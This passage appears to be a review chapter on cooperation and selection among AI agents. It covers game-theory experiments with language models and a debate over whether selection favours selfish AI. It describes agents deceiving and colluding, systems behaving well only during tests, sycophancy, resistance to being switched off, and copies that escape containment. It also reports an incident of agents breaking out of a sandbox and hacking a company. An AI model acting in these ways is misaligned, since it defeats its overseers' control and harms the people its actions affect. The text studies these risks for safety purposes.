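An earlier experiment with pairs found that selection favoured cooperation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. They started with populations of 12 players, in which a copy of one player, usually a high earner, repeatedly replaced another player chosen at random until only one of the three attitudes was left.

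Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over when the models received the plainest of three prompts. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
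| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected from chance alone | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggression fails here because most of the cooperative strategies retaliate. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3 per round against each other. Errors also led cooperators to retaliate against each other. When most players were aggressive and errors were common, the newer models' results came close to chance.

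Models can also get better at aggression. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked four models to criticise and rewrite their strategies, the aggressive strategies improved relative to the cooperative ones in all four. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies took over from an equal start 23% of the time, up from 2% before the rewrite.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a companion study of models from four Chinese companies, found aggressive takeovers in 1% to 9% of runs from an equal start. The average was 5%, the same as for the Western models. Qwen3-Max wrote the most uncompromising aggressors, which never cooperated with anyone. They took over least often because everyone retaliated against them.

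GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never took over in the experiments with pairs, but its selfish strategies dominated groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the size of the experiment or the method of selection explains such differences. Group size probably explains much of the difference, because groups of four and of 64 had very different outcomes despite having the same users, models and copying rule. In a large anonymous group, unlike in a pair, an agent cannot retaliate against a defector without harming everyone else. The length of the games may also matter, since retaliation has far more time to become worthwhile in 1,000 rounds than in 20.

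The experiments with pairs are also a weak test of evolutionary stability. They started with many aggressors and ended when only one attitude remained, so no new mutants arrived. Cooperative and neutral strategies earned almost the same, and chance often decided between them. In a longer experiment, more lenient strategies could also spread by chance and let defectors in.

### Getting ahead by losing less

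A larger population can favour cooperation even though a larger group undermines it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept groups at six players and varied the population size. Each player had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, everyone risked losing what they had left. Huynh and colleagues had five models play in various combinations, and calculated which would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more.

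In a population of only six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the risk of loss is 90% and Qwen contributes 18 units while the other five players contribute 20 each, the group misses its target by 2 units. On average, the others then keep 2 units each and Qwen keeps 2.2, although everyone would have kept 20 if Qwen had contributed in the last round. Withholding that contribution leaves Qwen 17.8 units worse off but 0.2 ahead of the others, and only its relative payoff affects selection when its groupmates are its only competitors. At this risk, groups of the models that selection favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

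In a population of 30, groups without Qwen keep their 20 units each, and Qwen has to compete with them too. At moderate and high risk, selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. This change occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents. It resembles the result in repeated game theory that small populations favour rivals and large ones favour partners.

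Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which the prompts evolved. The prompts came to produce defection when selection acted on individuals, but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

### Honest and deceptive agents

Reading another agent's program could make deception harder. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs for ten successive matches, and let each copy see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some that they could deceive wherever it helped.

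Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest type and the deceptive type were stable once common, so the outcome depended on which was more common at the start. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Here the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think honesty may have done better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is simple to program.

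After the first match, the programs themselves read their opponents' code much less. The models adapted mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. The experiment is therefore closer to ordinary reciprocity than to program equilibrium.

Agents can also tell each other what they intend to do. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave each copy of the small model Gemma-3-12B one of three hidden personas. The neutral persona told the agent to maximise only its own payoff, the benevolent one to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceiver to mislead others for its own benefit. The game reversed 10% of moves, so an agent could pass off a deliberate defection as an accident.

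In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents recover from accidents. Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. In a benevolent population, a benevolent agent earned 1.90 per round, a neutral one 1.84 and a deceiver 1.63. Benevolence was thus evolutionarily stable by a small margin, and it was stable in 70% of the samples when the data were resampled to allow for chance. However, the benevolent population wasn't especially cooperative. Neutral agents earned more among themselves, averaging 2.33 out of a possible 3.

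Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game modelled on Cleanup. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested apples, the deceiver had promised to clean. The others could not keep it away from the apples, so they cleaned more to make up for it. In these experiments, messages helped cooperators only when they could withhold cooperation from a liar.

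### One persuasive agent

Cooperation can also spread by argument, without any agent earning more or leaving more copies. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents played a prisoner's dilemma against another team, discussing each round before voting on their move. Teams of the unmodified model Qwen3-14B cooperated 24.8% of the time. With one member trained to argue for cooperation, the rate rose to 62.2%. It rose only to 38% when that member could announce its vote but not argue.

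Part of the effect lasted when Hsing and colleagues removed the trained agents after cooperation had become common. Cooperation in teams that had contained a trained agent fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. But arguments for defection spread just as well. One agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among copies of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 62% to 13%.

This game doesn't remove teams that do badly, so it can't show whether persuaded teams would survive competition. They might not, because Hsing and colleagues trained the persuasive agent only on examples in favour of cooperating whatever the opponent had done, and discarded those in favour of retaliation. A team that consistently followed the agent's advice would cooperate unconditionally, so defectors could exploit it.

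### Contracts, mediators and sanctions

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. Six models played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. In single-round games without any mechanism, all the models defected. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repetition with the same partner, reputation among changing partners, a mediator or a contract.

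A mediator chooses moves for players who delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Against a partner who delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against a defector, both earn 1. A selfish player therefore never loses by delegating. A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose each player agrees to pay the other 1.5 for defecting while the other cooperates. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

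Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition became much less effective when partners varied. Tewolde and colleagues also put the models' payoffs into the replicator equation. Selection made cooperation more frequent under these mechanisms, whereas it had nearly eliminated cooperation in the anonymous groups of 64.

In most of their explanations, the models gave their own payoff as at least part of the reason, so cooperation didn't depend on their claiming to care about each other. But the experiment assumes that the mediator keeps to its plan and that players make the payments they agreed to. It therefore doesn't test how such commitments are enforced or whether the enforcers can be bribed, which are problems Hurwicz raised.

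Language models can also sanction each other directly. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let them choose between groups with and without sanctions, much as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Some models kept up high levels of cooperation. Models trained to reason at length before acting, such as OpenAI's o1, did much worse and often chose to free ride. In the experiments with people, more intelligent players cooperated more, but they were playing in pairs, where cooperating was in their own interest.

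### Agents that change with experience

An agent can also change its behaviour without selection, because it remembers what has worked. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B not to collude, then had them play three rounds in groups of eight. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents who refused kept what they had. An agent could therefore expect to gain by colluding if it thought success was more likely than failure.

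When collusion needed four agents, the training reduced it from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. But it became more common again as agents saw it succeed. When it needed six or eight agents, early failures made them less likely to collude. Han and colleagues describe the return to collusion as drift towards self-interest, but the colluders were also cooperating with each other, for selfish reasons and against their trainers' wishes. People who deploy AI agents may therefore not always want them to cooperate.

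The same paper's other experiment is weaker evidence of self-interest. Agents could solve mathematics problems with a programming tool, which reduced their payoff by 0.7, or without it, which reduced their payoff by 0.2. After practising on easy problems, they used the tool less on hard ones too. One trained model cut its tool use on hard problems from 57.3% to 17.2%, which saved about 0.2 per problem. But its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, and because a correct answer was worth 5, the extra wrong answers lost it about 0.7 per problem. A selfish agent that understood its interests would have kept using the tool on hard problems, but this one had learned a bad habit of avoiding it.

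### Selfish on request

In most of these experiments, an agent is selfish because it was prompted to be. The collective-risk study shows how much the prompt can matter. When the collective risk is zero, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody. The table shows how many of their 40 units models still contributed at zero risk, under a neutral prompt and under one that added that only their own payoff mattered.

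| | Neutral prompt | Told that only their own payoff mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Neither self-interest nor concern for others can explain these contributions, which Huynh and colleagues call a default. This default may also be why models can look generous in one experiment and consistently defect in another, such as the one in which Tewolde and colleagues gave them selfish goals.

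Models don't always respond to a prompt as the experimenter intended. In the common resource game, strategies prompted by the word "collective" were more like the selfish strategies than like those prompted by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientists sharing their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the scientists to commercial engineers. A model's training thus limits the strategies that selection can act on.

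Language models have also been trained on text about these games. Willis and colleagues found that the models wrote strategies typical of game theory even when the prompt disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a trade negotiation. Many of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat. An agent never exposed to accounts of Axelrod's tournaments might not have come up with tit-for-tat, so these experiments are poor evidence of what intelligent agents with a different history would do.

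The way models write new strategies can produce changes that look like evolution. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which they could donate to each other. After each generation, the top-earning half survived and passed on advice to newly created agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. But Claude might simply tend to write a slightly more generous strategy each time it revises one. Telling this apart from selection requires a comparison group in which survival doesn't depend on earnings, and Vallinder and Hughes didn't have one.

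Reproduction was simulated too. None of these agents had to earn enough to pay for its own hardware, and none could copy itself. In the main study by Willis and colleagues, the users who copied each other were also simulated and considered only earnings, whereas real users may stay with a brand they like or decide that switching is too much trouble.

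## Selection on AI systems in use

Outside experiments, people decide which AI systems to copy. A company releases one model and shelves another, a customer switches to a cheaper assistant, and a programmer adapts an agent that already works. Whether these choices produce selfish systems depends on which traits people choose and on who is harmed when a system takes advantage of someone.

### From competition to selfishness

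Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. He argues that companies and armed forces competing with rivals will adopt the AI systems that work best and let those systems make more and more decisions. The systems differ, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread faster than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because users liked its features, and Microsoft eventually dropped Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

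Selection then favours selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that increases an agent's propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent that never breaks it, plus the illegal ones. If each agent earns 100 for its owner by legal means, and the first also finds five chances to gain 10 illegally, each with a 10% risk of a fine of 40, then the expected fine is 4 per chance and the first agent earns 130 on average. A system that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast an equally useful one that is easy to switch off.

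Finally, Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that make people cooperate need not make AI systems cooperate with people. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, so people rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other. Selection between groups could do the same, because groups of AI systems would do better without human members who contribute nothing. Moral reasoning would protect people only if it can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. An AI system that aimed to maximise pleasure, for example, might replace humans with machines that enjoy life more. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to cooperate mostly with each other.

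Selection on AI systems can begin without the systems copying themselves. *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, points out that developers already choose between models by their size, speed and benchmark scores. The thing copied can be a whole model, or just a trait or a pattern in the numbers that determine its behaviour. Selection for capability therefore need not spread deception too. If the most capable model on the market is also deceptive, a rival can copy the training method that made it capable and try to leave out the deception. This fails only if the same method produces both.

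The second step uses a very broad meaning of "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system's behaviour as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because humans lose some control. By that standard, a tool can be selfish while doing exactly what its owner asked. Hendrycks's historical evidence is limited in a similar way. Developers clearly gave up transparency for performance when they moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands, but this doesn't show that they favour systems that exploit people.

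### Wolves and spaniels

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, without a breeder, and they argue that only this kind of selection gives good reason to expect selfishness.

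Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and feral if they escape that control. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this test, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue. Spaniels' genes for floppy ears get copied because people like floppy ears. Saying that the genes manipulate humans into copying them adds nothing to this explanation.

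Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could similarly select the most lethal AI weapons. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems would probably become selfish and domineering if they competed for survival and reproduced without human control for many generations, but they doubt that ordinary commercial competition meets these conditions.

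Boudry and Friederich's best evidence is that some dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer as standards rose. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its designers often can't explain what it does. But they note that for most of history breeders shaped their animals without knowing anything about DNA, though the crops they bred sometimes turned out poisonous.

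Airline passengers want safe planes because they would die in a crash, but the user of an AI agent has much less reason to care how it treats other people. A user whose agent is negotiating a price may be pleased if it misleads the seller. Domestication therefore gives some protection to the people who select the agents, but not to strangers. In the simulations with 512 users, the users controlled all the copying, yet in groups of 64 they spread selfish strategies that left almost nothing in the common pot.

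Fines can change what owners want, as they did for Kant's devils. In the earlier example, a 30% risk of being fined would make breaking the law unprofitable.

### What people can withhold

Whether reciprocity can protect people also depends on who controls reproduction. As with tit-for-tat, a selfish AI agent does better by cooperating if the continuation probability w is above c/v, where c is what it gives up in each round and v is what the person's help is worth to it. With w = 0.9 and c = 1, v has to be above about 1.11, however much or little the person benefits. If people did not control reproduction and had only their labour to offer, v could fall below this threshold once AI systems became better at everything, as Hendrycks expects them to.

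But people also own the hardware, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to copy. While they do, they can withhold what an agent most needs to propagate. A selfish AI system would then have a strong reason to cooperate with its owner, and selection would favour systems that cooperated even if they had no motive for doing so. Hendrycks's third step is therefore much more convincing once people have lost this control, and much of the later debate is about how they might lose it.

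### From breeding to an ecosystem

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The programs in Tierra, for example, evolved in a small, closed ecosystem.

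They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool that did not help them escape, but developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and evade control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the risk doesn't require human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. Evolving AI could also change much faster than animals do, because systems can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats selection among existing variants, inheritance of learned improvements, and searches that the agents themselves direct as separate processes.

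Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect containment selects for the ability to escape. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading without permission, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold. After three rounds, the number of ordinary copies has fallen from 999,000 to 999, but there are still 1,000 hidden copies. The clean-up has reduced the total population by 99.8% and raised the share of hidden copies from 0.1% to about 50%. Further rounds at the same strength won't reduce the number of hidden copies.

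Centralised control of copying might prevent such a situation, but anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues, who say that users, hobbyists and competitors then all shape which versions spread. They consider this "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, online platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack.

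### Many breeders

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without a plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of medieval Europe. They wanted different things, so they got different varieties and breeds. Having many selectors may therefore make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. The harm done by criminals who breed AI for attacks comes from what the criminals want, much as cigarettes were addictive because tobacco companies deliberately made them so.

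Boudry applies the same test to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. The system takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. None of the agents reproduces in the wild, so Boudry considers this breeding too.

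Boudry is right that selection by many breeders isn't blind, but this doesn't settle whether the resulting systems will cooperate. Breeders who compete with each other can face a public goods game of their own, in which each wants an agent that takes a little more than its share, even if they otherwise want different things. The variety of dog breeds is weak evidence here, because a spaniel's owner doesn't usually lose anything when a neighbour buys a greyhound.

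Boudry also compares AI systems to chess computers, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that some abilities can grow without any desire to dominate. The comparison is less informative about agents that can write software and use other computers, because a chess program can't use its skill at chess to escape control.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, and expects a long arms race if they do, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and domesticated AI systems could hunt the feral ones. But cheats have driven some laboratory populations of bacteria to extinction, so such arms races don't always end well. Boudry also mentions that early humans exterminated several large animals, but argues that those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas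 feral AI would face domesticated AI. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay on their owners' side.

### Can deception pay?

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even careful breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly in one task out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If users then gave the system a million tasks, it would fail badly about 100 times.

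A system might also behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. For natural selection to explain it, small increases in selfishness would have to accumulate over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against them. Boudry adds that companies retrain models caught deceiving, so deception currently seems to reduce a model's chances of survival.

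Retraining selects against deception that people detect. But it can produce either an honest model or one that is better at avoiding detection, and a developer who looks only at the test score can't tell which.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the pattern fools predators. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing comparable, because its propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone, and that when it produces a deceptive answer, it is imitating the deceptive people in its training data.

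This may be true of a single conversation, but it is less clear over several versions of a model. Hendrycks points out that when people reward a model for telling the truth, they are rewarding it for saying what they believe to be true. Suppose users prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth 60% of the time, and a company trains the next version on their preferences. Flattery then becomes more common because it misled people successfully. This is a feedback loop between misleading people and being copied, although humans operate it. It does not require the models to have desires. Boudry himself describes current systems as sycophantic and attributes this to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers.

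Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that blind selection of AI would be dangerous, and endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how close such selection is. Müller and colleagues want regulation now because the worst outcome is so bad. Boudry objects that this precaution also does harm, and cites the delays it caused to nuclear power and to a COVID vaccine.

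### Teams of selfless systems

Selfless AI systems might survive competition if they work better together. Suppose each of four agents on a team can produce 10 units. An agent that helps its teammates produces 1 unit less but raises the output of each of the other three by 1. The table shows output per agent.

| Team | Helpers | Non-helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Four helpers | 12 | – |
| Three helpers, one non-helper | 11 | 13 |
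| Four non-helpers | – | 10 |

A customer who compares whole teams will choose the four helpers, but one who looks for the most productive agent in the mixed team will copy the non-helper. Researchers faced the same choice with bacteria when they decided whether productive tubes would contribute more to the next generation.

Cooperation has an advantage among AI systems because a customer can fill a team with copies of one model. Agents that help their teammates then work only with other helpers, so it no longer matters whether the customer measures individual agents or whole teams. If companies replace whole teams at once, selection between teams could be very strong.

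This supports the objection that selfless AI systems could outcompete selfish ones, but only for selflessness toward teammates. Suppose a team can gain 1 unit per agent by a method that harms outsiders by 2 units, such as flooding a shared service with requests. Helpers that use this method produce 13 units each instead of 12, so customers who look only at output will choose them over helpers that spare outsiders. Hendrycks describes a similar pattern in chimpanzees, which can be generous to their own troop and merciless to others.

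Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could, with human help, form a coalition against any system that tried to seize power. Hendrycks calls this coalition a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. It would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if its members turned on humans. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks wants the coalition to depend on people, as algae inside a coral depend on the coral for shelter while giving it up to 90% of the organic material they make. But AI systems that could work more efficiently without people would be under pressure to end that dependence.

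### One individual made of humans and AI

Humans and AI systems might also cooperate because neither could reproduce without the other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested that the two could become parts of a new kind of evolutionary individual, much as separate microbes once merged to form complex cells. For selection to act on the pair, children would have to inherit AI systems that resemble their parents'. This doesn't require any change to human genes, because a society could have a rule that each child receives an AI system derived from those their parents used.

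*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), a later paper by the same biologist, compares this with two other routes. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, but change the conditions under which humans evolve. Current language models fit this route. In the second, AI systems reproduce independently and form partnerships with humans. These partnerships would need policing or a choice of partners to keep the interests of humans and AI systems aligned.

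An inherited AI system would have a reason to look after its human partner even if it were entirely selfish, because it would leave copies only through that person's children. But their interests would still differ, because the system would benefit from the person having more children whether or not that made the person happier or freer. For example, if someone wants two children and their assistant persuades them to have three, the assistant leaves 50% more copies.

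Rainey thinks businesses may already be suited to a similar change. Firms compete and vary, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and decisions were all in an AI system, someone could copy that system, recruit new staff and start a second company much like the first. Competition could then favour whichever combinations of business and AI produced the most successful descendants. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI system's routines, so the humans would be the ones domesticated.

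Creating AI also does not guarantee humans the leading role. When two microbes merged into the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey, who describes this analysis of humans and AI as speculative, thinks humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Cooperation between humans and AI would then be extremely stable, but humans would have little control over it.

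### Which systems get copied?

There is little evidence on selection among AI systems in use. Both sides rely mostly on comparisons with dogs, crops, browsers and reactors rather than data on which AI agents people copied and why.

The most direct observations concern what AI systems can do. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Readers of Boudry's second essay objected by citing an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such abilities make an ecosystem possible, but one would form only if the copies also survived, differed from each other and passed on their differences. Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying is not yet a result of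 evolution.

In open-ended use, agents can already acquire traits worth inheriting. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. They propose checking any such system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
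- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Rewards, sales, engagement or survival favour some variants.
- It has access to an environment such as the web, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records, which would show the version of an agent that each new version came from. These records would be most useful if they included the versions people abandoned and why, because records of surviving versions alone can't show whether restraint made an agent less likely to be copied.

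Even complete records would need careful interpretation, because a trait can become rarer without selection among agents. Suppose half of 1,000 agents avoid exploiting outsiders, and a year later only 40% do. This could happen if each restrained agent left one copy while each of the others left 1.5, giving 500 restrained agents out of 1,250. It could also happen if all agents left equally many copies but developers removed the restraint from a fifth of those that had it. Only the first is selection among agents. The Price equation could separate the two if the records linked each agent to its descendants.

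It would also help to know whether users favor agents that benefit them by harming others. For example, a booking agent might reserve tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine at the last minute, so that its user gets the best table and the other restaurants lose customers. A company could randomly give some users this agent and others one that reserves a single table, then compare how many keep using each. Telling only half of the users about the cancellations would show whether those who keep the first agent accept the cancellations or just don't know about them.

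Researchers could also test for selection where AI systems share a resource. AI companies use crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, which can overload a small website. Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests an hour, and ten crawlers each send 100. If one crawler doubles its requests, its owner gets fresher data, but the site slows down for all ten crawlers and every other visitor. Researchers could use the site's logs to identify the crawlers that hold back, and sales figures to check whether their owners lose customers. If restraint loses them customers, people are selecting against it, even though every crawler remains under human control.
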